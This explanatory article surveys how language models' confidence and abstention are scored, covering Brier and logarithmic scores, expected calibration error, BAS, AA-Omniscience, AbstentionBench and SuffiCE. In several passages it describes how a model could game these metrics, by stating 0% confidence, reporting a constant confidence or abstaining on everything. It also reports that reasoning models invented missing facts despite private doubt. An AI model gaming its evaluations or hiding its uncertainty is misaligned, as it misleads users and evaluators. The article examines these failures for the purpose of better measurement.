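The philosopher Levinstein reads the theorem as linking accuracy to practical value. Averaging people's expected losses over the decisions they might base on a probability gives a proper score. A test designer who picks the Brier score therefore assumes that readers' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The designer no longer has to choose one penalty, but has to decide which thresholds matter most.

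### The Behavioral Alignment Score

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) evaluates language models using the average on the penalty scale, under the name Behavioral Alignment Score. Its formula matches the one above. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). Its slope in s is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero only at s = p, so the score is strictly proper.

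For the user with two vegetarian orders, "yes" has an expected score of 0.23 at 60% confidence, 0.22 at 50% and −0.25 at 95%. At 0% confidence the score is zero, because no reader would use the answer. A negative score therefore means that, on average over the thresholds, readers would have done better to ignore the model than to follow its confidence.

Wu and colleagues asked twelve models to answer three sets of questions and give a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer. Scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, ranged from 0.39 to 0.76. On SimpleQA they were all below zero, from −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini to −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1. Scores on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, ranged from −6.52 for Phi-4 to 0.57 for GPT-oss, which solved 75% of the problems.

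More accurate models generally scored higher, but there were exceptions. GPT-4o solved 11.7% of the AIME problems and Mistral's small model solved only 5%, but GPT-4o scored lower (−5.06 versus −1.68) because it was far more confident in its wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues also found pairs of models that other measures didn't distinguish. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium model had nearly the same accuracy, almost identical calibration errors (68.1% and 68.8%) and an equally weak ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. But Llama scored −2.97 and the Mistral model −1.26. Llama had given more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

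Two simple remedies raised the scores. When Wu and colleagues asked five of the models for three candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1, Llama's score on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25, and the other four models also improved. Asking the models to judge an answer in a separate step was less reliable, improving GPT-4o-mini's score a good deal but barely changing Phi-4's.

The other remedy was recalibration. The researchers used 1,000 questions to learn how often answers were right at each level of stated confidence, then corrected the confidence on 1,000 others. Llama's calibration error fell from 68.1% to 1.5%, and its score rose to 0.024. But Llama was right on 19.4% of the questions, and a model that attached 19.4% confidence to every answer would score nearly as well, at 0.194 + 0.806 × ln 0.806, or about 0.020. The four other recalibrated models also scored within 0.01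 of what they would have scored with the same confidence on every answer. Recalibration removed the models' overconfidence, but the corrected confidence levels were almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

Because ln(1 − s) has no lower limit, Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, so a wrong answer given at "100%" confidence scores about −8.2. With a cap of 99.9999%, it would score −12.8. Models often claim certainty, so the size of a bad score depends partly on the cap. One wrong label can also cancel the credit for eight right answers.

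The score depends on the choice of weights too. Wu and colleagues also tried weights that favour high thresholds, for settings where errors are dangerous. With a weight of 3t², GPT-4o's score on AIME fell from −5.06 to −13.61.

In these tests, the Behavioral Alignment Score was highly correlated with the logarithmic loss, as expected given that errors at high confidence dominate both. The two diverge on models that are often too cautious. A right answer at 1% confidence loses 4.6 under the logarithmic loss, but only 0.99 compared with a perfect reply under the Behavioral Alignment Score, which treats it as a missed opportunity. The new score's main practical advantage may be its zero point, which immediately shows whether the model's confidence was worth following. Most of the twelve models tested are now well out of date, so the rankings matter less than the method.

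### Calibration, resolution and the base rate

A Brier score combines several qualities in one number. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them. Group all the forecasts that state the same probability. Then

Brier score = calibration − resolution + base rate.

The calibration term is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the outcome's frequency in that group. The resolution term is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, f, so it is high when the forecasts separate cases where the outcome is common from cases where it is rare. The base-rate term is f(1 − f).

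The table compares four assistants on the earlier example of a thousand users with two vegetarian orders, where 90% of the half who ordered no meat are vegetarian, as are 30% of the half who also ordered chicken. It also includes expected calibration error, which is explained below.

| Stated chance for each half | Calibration | Resolution | Base rate | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
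| 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 100% and 100% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The assistant that says 90% and 30% gets the best Brier score, as it should. But the one that says a flat "yes" for the first half and "no" for the second beats the one that says 60% about everyone, because it gains more from reading the records than it loses by being overconfident. So a good Brier score alone doesn't prove that a model expresses doubt well.

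Comparing models is harder when the forecast is a model's confidence in its own answer, because the base rate is then the model's accuracy, which differs between models. A model that is right on 3% of questions and always reports 3% confidence gets a Brier score of about 0.03. One that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence gets 0.25, a worse score, though its answers are far more useful.

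A model could exploit this by answering a question about someone's birthday with "31 February, 0% confident", which gets a perfect Brier score. The averages over thresholds don't have this fault. The one based on the Brier score includes half a point for a right answer, so its expected value for an honest report is p²/2, which rises with p. The expected Behavioral Alignment Score also rises with p when the report is honest. To maximize either average, a model has to choose its most likely answer and state its real confidence in it.

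### Expected calibration error

Many papers on language models report expected calibration error instead. To compute it, a tester sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. The result is easy to explain, since an error of 20% means that confidence and accuracy differ by 20 points on average.

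Calibration error is easy to game when used as a score. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. So does a model that always reports its average success rate, as *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on image and text classifiers, points out. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a method that assigned the same confidence to every answer had a calibration error of 0.01 but a Brier score of 0.17.

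On a finite test, the constant report can even have a lower calibration error than the honest one. Suppose the assistant gives ten users a 90% chance of being vegetarian and ten others a 30% chance, and both probabilities are right. By chance, eight of the first ten are vegetarian and four of the second. Each bin is off by 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.10. If the assistant had said 60% for all twenty, the error would be zero, because twelve of them are vegetarian. The Brier score, where lower is better, is still better for the informed reports, at 0.21 compared with 0.24 for the constant one.

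*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that under expected calibration error and the other calibration measures then in use, replacing every report with the average of all the reports never increases the error, whatever the outcomes. This is because gaps in opposite directions cancel when bins merge. In the paper's simplest example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. If every honest report is a different number, each one sits in its own bin, and the error is at least 1/3 however many cases the test includes. Reporting 50% every time instead gives an error that shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows.

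Wider bins reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that honest reports spread over m bins have a sampling error that grows with the square root of m. With 15 bins, the error is roughly four times that of a constant report. Lu, Wu and colleagues also compared versions of one image classifier, first with 5 bins and then with 2,000, and the apparent relation between calibration and predictive quality reversed. A researcher could therefore change which model looked better calibrated by changing the number of bins.

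### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known calibration results for language models come from Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They ask each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. They then report a variant of expected calibration error that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89%. GPT-5 answered 25.3% correctly and had an error of 50%.

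A calibration error of 89% reveals severe overconfidence. A model with GPT-4o's accuracy would get that error by reporting 92% confidence in every answer. But a low error wouldn't show that a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-4o could have brought its error close to zero by reporting 3% every time, and GPT-5 by reporting 25%.

Accuracy also affects the comparison. If a model kept reporting 92% confidence while its accuracy rose from 2.7% to 25.3%, its calibration error would fall from 89% to 67%. More than half of the drop in calibration error from GPT-4o to GPT-5 could therefore have come from answering more questions correctly, without any improvement in judging which answers might be wrong.

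The choice of questions also matters, because contributors could generally submit a question only if leading models had failed it. Suppose one of those models is 60% confident about a group of candidate questions and gets 60% of them right. The screening removes most of the questions it gets right and keeps those it gets wrong, so the same confidence looks far too high on the final exam. This should matter less for GPT-5, which came out after the exam, although models tend to fail some of the same questions. The overconfidence is still real, but the exam probably overstates how bad it is on ordinary questions.

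### Calibration measures that reward honesty

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) examines whether a measure can detect miscalibration without giving forecasters a reason to misreport. The Brier score doesn't fully do this, because it stays at 0.24 for honest, perfectly calibrated forecasts of 60%, whereas a calibration measure should approach zero as the test grows.

Hartline and colleagues found a measure that makes honest reports optimal. They divide the reports into those below and those above a cut-off between 0 and 1. In each group, they subtract the number of times the outcome occurred from the sum of the reports and square the result. They then add the two squares, divide by the square of the number of cases, and average over all possible cut-offs. The expected result is the squared bias of the reports plus a term for random variation, which the reports can't affect. Honest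 reports make the bias zero, so no other reports have a lower expected result.

With a random sample of n users, the assistant that says 90% and 30% has an expected error of 0.15/n on this measure, and the one that says 60% about everyone has 0.24/n. These are their Brier scores divided by n. This is a better calibration measure because it no longer rewards the assistant for discarding information, but it can't replace the Brier score because the reward for keeping information is tiny on a large test.

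Even with this correction, the honest report isn't always safe, because a model that chooses which answer it will be marked on can lower its calibration error by choosing a worse one. Lu and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty for wrong answers. The penalty shrinks as the test grows, and it serves the same purpose as the half point for a right answer in the average over thresholds.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no valid calibration measure can be perfectly truthful if the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. After a run of bad luck, the forecaster can balance its record by misreporting on later questions whose outcomes are certain. This limit rarely applies to tests of language models, because most of them mark all the answers at the end.

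Another approach keeps ordinary calibration error but requires it to be low within groups of similar questions and answers, not just on average. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2025) propose this in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, arguing that calibration on average is hard to use for decisions. The assistant that says 60% about everyone would fail this test because it is off by 30 points in each half of the records. But the tester would detect the error only by separating the users who order chicken from the rest.

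### The Distributional Correctness Score

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, criticizes proper scores for overlooking the difference between probability placed on wrong answers and probability placed on "I don't know". Suppose two models each put 40% on the right option of a multiple-choice question. One puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", while the other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know". Burns considers the first more dangerous because nearly all of its remaining probability is on wrong answers.

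The logarithmic loss is 0.92 for both models. If "I don't know" counts as one more wrong option, the Brier score is even slightly better for the first model (0.529 against 0.537, where lower is better). Burns is right that these scores don't reflect the difference between the models.

His alternative, the Distributional Correctness Score, subtracts the total probability on wrong answers from the probability on the right answer, then multiplies the result by 1 minus the probability on "I don't know". A model scores 1 if it puts all its probability on the right answer, −1 if it puts it all on a wrong one, and 0 if it puts it all on "I don't know". The first model gets −0.19 and the second gets 0.12.

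Those comparisons assume that the marker knows which answer is right. A model has to choose its report before it knows this, so whether a score rewards honesty depends on the expected score for each report. The table gives these expected scores for the user with two vegetarian orders.

| "Yes" | "No" | "I don't know" | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.07 |
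| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.20 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Moving the doubt from "no" to "I don't know" raises the score, as Burns intends, but claiming certainty raises it much more. The honest report scores only a fifth as much as the certain "yes".

The same thing happens with any number of options. Let d be the probability on "I don't know", and c the expected share of the remaining probability that falls on the right answer. The expected score is (1 − d)²(2c − 1). The model maximizes c by putting all of the remaining probability on its most likely answer. The best value of d is then 0 if that answer has more than a 50% chance of being right, and 1 if it has less. The best report therefore always puts all the probability on either one answer or "I don't know", as with a single penalty. Burns lets testers raise the penalty for wrong answers, which moves the threshold but doesn't make intermediate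 reports worthwhile.

Burns accepts that the score is "intentionally not a proper scoring rule". He argues that test questions have fixed answers, so there is no true frequency for a model to report, and that the aim is trustworthy behaviour rather than calibrated probabilities. But whether a user is vegetarian is also a fixed fact, and the assistant still has to say how strongly two orders support that conclusion. Giving five times as many points for certainty as for an honest 60% seems a poor way to encourage trustworthy behaviour.

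The results are also hard to interpret. Burns tested six small models on twelve sets of questions, and on half of the sets every model scored below zero. The best score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which it was 67.8% accurate. If that model had put 100% on its top choice every time, it would have scored at least 0.678 − 0.322 = 0.356, so some of its shortfall was a penalty for being unsure. Burns, however, treats the low scores as evidence of a tendency to hallucinate.

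A tester could measure the difference that concerns Burns without this side effect by asking for probabilities over only the possible answers and recording separately whether the model would rather abstain. The tester can then grade the probabilities with a proper score and the decision with a stated penalty.

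## How is abstention measured over a whole test?

Instead of a penalized score, many papers and leaderboards report rates, such as how often a model answers or how often its answers are right. Two such rates can rank the same models in opposite orders.

In an invented example, two models take a 100-question test. Model A gets 54 right and 6 wrong, and declines 40. Model B answers everything and gets 65 right and 35 wrong. The table also includes a program that replies "I don't know" to every question.

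| Measure | Model A | Model B | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (share of questions answered) | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 54% | 65% | 0% |
| Accuracy when answering | 90% | 65% | undefined |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 6% | 35% | 0% |
| Wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| Average score at L = 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0 |
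| Average score at L = 1 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average score at L = 3 | 0.36 | −0.40 | 0 |

With a penalty of L for each wrong answer, A averages 0.54 − 0.06L and B averages 0.65 − 0.35L. The two are equal at L = 0.11/0.29, or about 0.38, and A leads at any higher penalty. The break-even penalty corresponds to a threshold of 27.5%. B answered 40 more questions than A and got 11 more right, which is also 27.5%, so B's extra answers are useful only to someone who would act on answers with that low a chance of being right.

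All the rates in the table are easy to game. Guessing raises coverage and accuracy. If a model attempts only one question it is sure about, its accuracy when answering can reach 100%. Never answering brings both error rates down to zero.

A table of results should therefore always include the policy of abstaining on every question. Without it, readers may mistake a low error rate for good judgement, when a model that knows nothing can achieve one by abstaining. B scores worse than this policy at penalties above 1.86, and A does at penalties above 9.

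The last error rate, wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly, has another fault. Suppose A learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline and makes no new mistakes. It now has 74 right answers and still 6 wrong ones, but its error rate rises from 6/46 (13%) to 6/26 (23%), because each new right answer removes a question from the denominator.

### AA-Omniscience

This error rate is widely used. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calls it the hallucination rate and reports it for AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. It equals the penalized score at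 L = 1 multiplied by 100. Model A would score 48 and model B 30.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, even leading models scored only slightly above zero. Version 1.1, announced in October 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), has 3,000 questions. It drops questions that had become too easy or were public, adds new ones and corrects faulty ones. Most models score lower on it than on the original because they lose the points for dropped questions they had answered correctly. Dropping those questions doesn't affect the hallucination rate, which leaves out correct answers.

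The next table combines net scores, accuracy and hallucination rates from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and from the company's October report on Gemini 4 Carbon. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | ≈ 4–5% | ≈ 37% | 54 | 11% |
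| Claude Opus 5.5 | ≈ 65% | ≈ 17% | ≈ 17% | 48 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | ≈ 22% | ≈ 10% | 46 | ≈ 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | ≈ 2% | ≈ 50% | 46 | 4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is two points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon on the net score, but its hallucination rate is more than ten times as high. Claude Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, but Fable answers about 90% of the questions and gets roughly a quarter of its answers wrong, while Argon answers about half and gets very few wrong.

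A net score of 46 is therefore a poor guide for anyone whose threshold isn't 50%. If the models gave the same answers under a penalty of 3, Argon would score about 42, Opus 13 and Fable 2. But they might abstain more if the instructions mentioned the higher penalty, as most models did in the SimpleQA experiment.

The hallucination rate also exaggerates differences between models. Carbon's rate is nearly three times Argon's, but Carbon gives only about twice as many wrong answers. The rest of the difference comes from Carbon's smaller denominator, because it gets ten more questions in every hundred right. A model can also have a low rate while knowing very little. On an older version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that small knows few of the answers, so it must have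 declined nearly every question.

Artificial Analysis combines accuracy and hallucination rate in a third way in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models. AA-Omniscience contributes up to 15 of the index's 100 points, with up to 10 for accuracy and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate. With these weights, Argon gets about 9.6 points and Opus about 9.0, which reverses their order on the net score.

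These weights set no fixed threshold for answering. If a is a model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, answering one more question raises its total only if the answer has more than a 1/(3 − 2a − h) chance of being right. This threshold is 50% for Argon and about 84% for Opus, so two models that are equally sure of an answer could face opposite incentives because of how they did on the rest of the test. The net score seems better for this purpose because its threshold is the same for every model and test designers can state it in advance.

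### Comparing models at equal coverage

Model A's answers are more reliable than model B's, but A also declined some questions. To find out whether A is more capable or only abstains more, a tester can remove B's 40 least confident answers. If 54 of the remaining 60 are right, B does as well as A at the same coverage, and the two differ only in when they abstain. If 57 are right, B is the better model even at A's coverage. If only 45 are right, A is better at separating its reliable answers from its unreliable ones. The tester can also compare the models by instructing A to guess at the questions it declined.

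Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, describe a way to set a model's coverage in advance. The model first answers practice questions, and each answer gets an uncertainty score, based for example on the probability the model assigned to its own words. For a coverage of 60%, the tester sets the cut-off so that about 60% of the practice answers score below it. The model then answers a new question only if its uncertainty score is below the cut-off. With n practice questions, the chance that it answers is at least 60% and exceeds 60% by less than 1/(n + 1).

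This guarantee assumes that the new questions resemble the practice ones. For example, a cut-off based on users with long order histories would not guarantee how often the assistant answers users who have just signed up.

An earlier method limits the chance that a model both answers and is wrong, which is 6% for model A. Xu and colleagues prefer to control the accuracy of the answers a model gives, which is 90% for A, because users can see whether the model has answered. This accuracy seems closer to what a user needs to know, and a model can't improve it by declining at random. Accuracy still has to appear next to coverage, because a model could otherwise do well by answering only the easiest questions.

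At a fixed coverage, there are only two ways to raise this figure:

accuracy when answering = (share of right answers kept × accuracy) / coverage.

If B keeps 54 of its 65 right answers, or 83%, the formula gives 0.83 × 0.65 / 0.60 = 0.90. A model can improve by getting more questions right to begin with, or by withholding fewer of its right answers.

### Risk-coverage curves and AUROC

A risk-coverage curve shows how often a model's answers are wrong at each level of coverage, from answering only its most confident questions to answering all of them. To draw it, a tester collects an answer and a confidence for every question, sorts the answers from most to least confident, and works down the list. At each step, coverage is the share of all answers included so far, and risk is the share of the included answers that are wrong. The full curve is useful because a comparison at 60% coverage may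 give a different result at 30%. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

This example uses the same thousand users with two vegetarian orders. Of the half with meatless records, 90% are vegetarian, compared with 30% of the half who also order chicken. The table compares three assistants that judge each user.

| Answers and confidence | Right answers | Risk at 50% coverage | Area under the curve | AUROC |
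|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" at 90% for the meatless half, "no" at 70% for the rest | 80% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| The same answers, all at 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| "Yes" for everyone, at 90% for the meatless half and 30% for the rest | 60% | 10% | 0.19 | 0.81 |

All three are calibrated. The assistant in the top row has the smallest area because it gives good answers and is less confident in the half it is more likely to get wrong. Someone who can accept 10% errors could use its answers for half of the users. The assistant that is always 80% confident gives the same answers, but there is no way to pick out the safer ones.

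AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, gives a different order. The assistant in the top row gives 800 right answers, 450 of them at 90% confidence, and 200 wrong ones, 150 of them at 70%. The right answer therefore has higher confidence with probability 450/800 × 150/200 = 0.42. The two tie with probability 0.47, and a tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.66.

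The assistant that says "yes" about everyone scores 0.81, although it is wrong about 200 more users. It is wrong so often about the users who order chicken that its low confidence there predicts errors very well. AUROC only measures how well confidence separates a model's own right and wrong answers, so a model can raise it by giving worse answers. The area under the risk-coverage curve is safer, because replacing a right answer with a wrong one at the same place in the list always increases the area, which means a worse score.

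AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. Right answers are easier to separate from wrong ones on a test that combines simple sums with obscure trivia than on a test where all the questions are about equally hard. An AUROC of 0.8 on one test may therefore show less judgement than 0.7 on another.

Both measures use only the order of the answers, so neither would change if the assistant in the top row claimed 99.9% and 99% instead of 90% and 70%. Testers still need a proper score to detect that kind of overconfidence.

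The area under the curve gives the most weight to errors near the top of the list, because they count at almost every level of coverage. On a test of 100 questions, a wrong answer in first place adds 0.052 to the area, while one in last place, which counts only at full coverage, adds 0.0001. A single wrong gold label on a question that the model is very sure about can therefore distort the score a lot.

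Testers also need the model's answer to every question, including those it would otherwise decline. If they draw the curve only from the questions it answered, the model can reduce the area under the curve by declining the hard ones.

### Tests with unanswerable questions

All of these measures assume that every question has a right answer. Wen and colleagues distinguish two reasons for abstaining. The question may be impossible to answer from the available information, or the model may lack the knowledge to answer it. To test whether a model abstains in the first case, researchers mix answerable and unanswerable questions and label each one.

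Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines to answer. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. Recall rewards a model for noticing that something is missing, but a model that always abstains has perfect recall. Precision penalizes abstaining on answerable questions, but a model can get perfect precision by abstaining only once, on an obviously unanswerable question.

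Researchers often combine precision and recall in the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose half of 100 questions are unanswerable, and a model abstains on 30 of those and 10 of the answerable ones. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 score is 0.67. A model that always abstains has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and exactly the same F1 score. If 80 of the 100 questions were unanswerable, always abstaining would score 0.89.

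Two clearer figures would be the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines and the share of answerable questions that it declines. The model in the example declines 60% of the unanswerable questions and 20% of the answerable ones, while a model that always abstains declines 100% of both. Neither figure depends on what proportion of the test's questions are unanswerable.

The labels can still unfairly penalize a model for declining a question it can't answer correctly. If the question is labelled answerable, the model's abstention precision falls, even though a wrong guess would have been worse for the user. A test should therefore also report how often the model is right when it answers.

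### AbstentionBench

The broadest test of this kind is AbstentionBench, from Meta. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, reviewed 82 existing datasets and selected 17 that contain at least some questions a model should decline. They then made three more from well-known tests of mathematics and science by deleting the information that comes before the final question. The 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions and cover six reasons for abstaining:

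- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal views
- the context lacks necessary details
- the user's intention is unclear.

The question about the vegetarian user is closest to the fifth. In another example from the paper, someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

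Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama. They concentrated on recall because precision was generally high. Recall ranged from almost perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, but no model led on every dataset. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similar average recall, so size made almost no difference.

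Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In a comparison of two such models with the ordinary models they were built from, training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the training made the models more accurate. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. They sometimes expressed doubt in their chains of thought but gave a definite answer anyway.

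More reasoning didn't consistently improve abstention either. When the researchers raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), its accuracy rose, but its recall stayed about the same on one set of stripped mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training which rewards only right answers favours definite replies. This fits the argument about binary grading, though they didn't test a different reward.

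Telling the models when to abstain raised recall for both kinds of model without much loss of precision. So at least some of the failures came from the models' default behaviour rather than an inability to detect the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), a follow-up on reasoning models, supports this. It reports that the models' internal activity reflects whether a problem can be solved, even when they don't abstain.

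The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores are weak evidence about current ones. Argon's low hallucination rate shows that a much more capable model can decline often, but the questions it declines on AA-Omniscience have answers, and declining those may be a different skill from declining questions that have none. A fair rerun would also need new labels for some questions. AbstentionBench counts a question as unanswerable if its answer changed after the latest training cut-off among the models it tested, and a newer model may know the new answer.

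AbstentionBench uses Llama 3.1 8B to classify each reply as an abstention or not, and the classifications matched those of human markers on 88% of a sample. The benchmark defines abstention broadly, including replies that express uncertainty, add caveats or answer only part of the question. "Probably, but I can't be sure" would probably count as an abstention under this definition, although TRAPSBench would count it as an answer. A model that added a caveat to every reply could therefore get excellent recall, and the excess abstentions would show up only in its precision.

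The three datasets with deleted information also keep the original questions, so they offer a better check. A model that follows the evidence should answer only the complete version of each question. Average recall doesn't show whether it does, so a tester would have to score each pair together. Even then, the pairs compare only complete evidence with evidence missing an essential part, and evidence like the two vegetarian orders falls somewhere in between.

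## Does confidence follow the evidence when the history is sparse or weak?

A tester can find out by asking the same question with different evidence and checking whether the model's confidence changes with its chance of being right.

The stripped questions in AbstentionBench allow a crude version of this test, with the evidence either complete or missing an essential part. Li and colleagues fill in the middle. They make four to eight evidence states for each question, and have the model answer ten times from each one. The share of right answers is the state's success rate, which the model's confidence before answering should match. They set two requirements:

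- Calibration: among all the evidence states that get a confidence of c, the average success rate is c.
- Evidence sensitivity: when the evidence for a question changes, confidence changes by as much as the success rate does.

Calibration alone doesn't show that confidence follows the evidence, because a model can be calibrated while ignoring the evidence. Suppose a question has three equally likely evidence states, with success rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A constant confidence of 0.5 is calibrated, since the average success rate is 0.5. But it is 0.3 too high in the first state and 0.3 too low in the third, so its mean squared error against these rates is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06.

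Li and colleagues prove that the squared error always splits into two parts. The error between questions is the squared gap between a question's average confidence and its average success rate. The error within questions is half the average of δ² over all ordered pairs of the question's evidence states, including each state paired with itself. Here δ is the change in confidence between the two states minus the change in success rate.

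The proof splits the error at each state (confidence minus success rate) into the question's average error and a deviation from that average. The deviations sum to zero, so squaring and averaging the errors eliminates the cross term and leaves the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. The variance of any set of numbers is half the mean squared difference between pairs of them, and δ is the difference between the errors at two states.

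The table applies this to the same three evidence states.

| Confidence in the three states | Error between questions | Error within questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The model that reports 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 is slightly too cautious, but its confidence follows the evidence, and adding 0.1 to every report would correct the caution. Adding 0.3 to every report would also help the model that always reports 0.2, but the error within questions would remain at 0.06. The model in the bottom row overcommits most when the evidence is thinnest.

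When evidence is weak, even the best possible confidence estimates have some error. If 60% of users with two vegetarian orders are vegetarian and the assistant always answers "yes" about such users, its success rate is 1 for the vegetarians and 0 for the rest. Their records look the same, so the best it can do is report 60% confidence for everyone, which gives a mean squared error of 0.24. A tester should therefore compare models on the same questions and not expect any of them to reach zero error.

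### Decisive evidence or just more of it

Li and colleagues used three sets of questions. One, MIMIC, consists of real emergency admissions, and the model chooses among four abdominal diseases. Another, MedQA, consists of cases adapted from the US medical licensing exam, and the model names the diagnosis in its own words. Each evidence state contains the patient's history and a different selection of findings from the physical examination, imaging and other tests.

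Each MuSiQue question requires three facts from three Wikipedia paragraphs. One asks who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. The religion is Islam, the convert in MuSiQue's answer key is Ali, and the arbitrator is Abu Musa Ashaari. The evidence states range from the question alone to all three paragraphs. When a state includes paragraphs but fewer than three useful ones, the researchers add related but unhelpful ones to make three and shuffle the order, so the number of paragraphs doesn't indicate how many are useful.

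Confidence here is the probability that the model replies A (it has enough information to answer correctly) rather than S (it should seek more). On questions like the one about the arbitrator, confidence rose with each useful paragraph. It reached 0.71 with the first two, but the model was right only 6% of the time at that point because the answer was in the third.

The SuffiCE method fine-tunes a copy of the model so that the probability of A matches the success rate. It trains with the logarithmic loss, which is lowest on average when that probability equals the true success rate, even though ten answers give only a noisy estimate of the rate. After training, the model's confidence when given the first two paragraphs was 0.16.

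The next table compares SuffiCE with three alternatives for Qwen3.8-27B: the untrained probability of A, the confidence that the model states as a number, and Platt scaling. Platt scaling adjusts the untrained confidence to fit the success rates in the training data but doesn't change which evidence states get higher confidence than others. The change correlation measures whether confidence rises most when added evidence raises the success rate most. The Brier scores compare confidence with success rates instead of single outcomes, so they are lower than ordinary Brier scores.

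| Method | MIMIC: Brier | MIMIC: change correlation | MedQA: Brier | MedQA: change correlation | MuSiQue: Brier | MuSiQue: change correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.127 | 0.35 | 0.143 | 0.41 | 0.182 | 0.27 |
| Stated number | 0.112 | 0.22 | 0.174 | 0.36 | 0.203 | 0.35 |
| Platt scaling | 0.099 | 0.29 | 0.126 | 0.44 | 0.123 | 0.42 |
| SuffiCE | 0.080 | 0.45 | 0.091 | 0.49 | 0.092 | 0.72 |

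SuffiCE also had the best Brier score, AUROC and change correlation for the three other models, Kimi K2.6 and two smaller Qwen models. It cut the Brier score by 20–60% compared with the untrained confidence and by 5–28% compared with Platt scaling. Much of the original error was therefore in the overall level of confidence, which simple rescaling can correct. The gain in change correlation on MuSiQue, from 0.42 to 0.72, is better evidence that the model learned which paragraphs matter.

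Given the same prompt before training, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three sets of questions, while Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on all three. Apparent underconfidence can therefore depend as much on the model as on the evidence.

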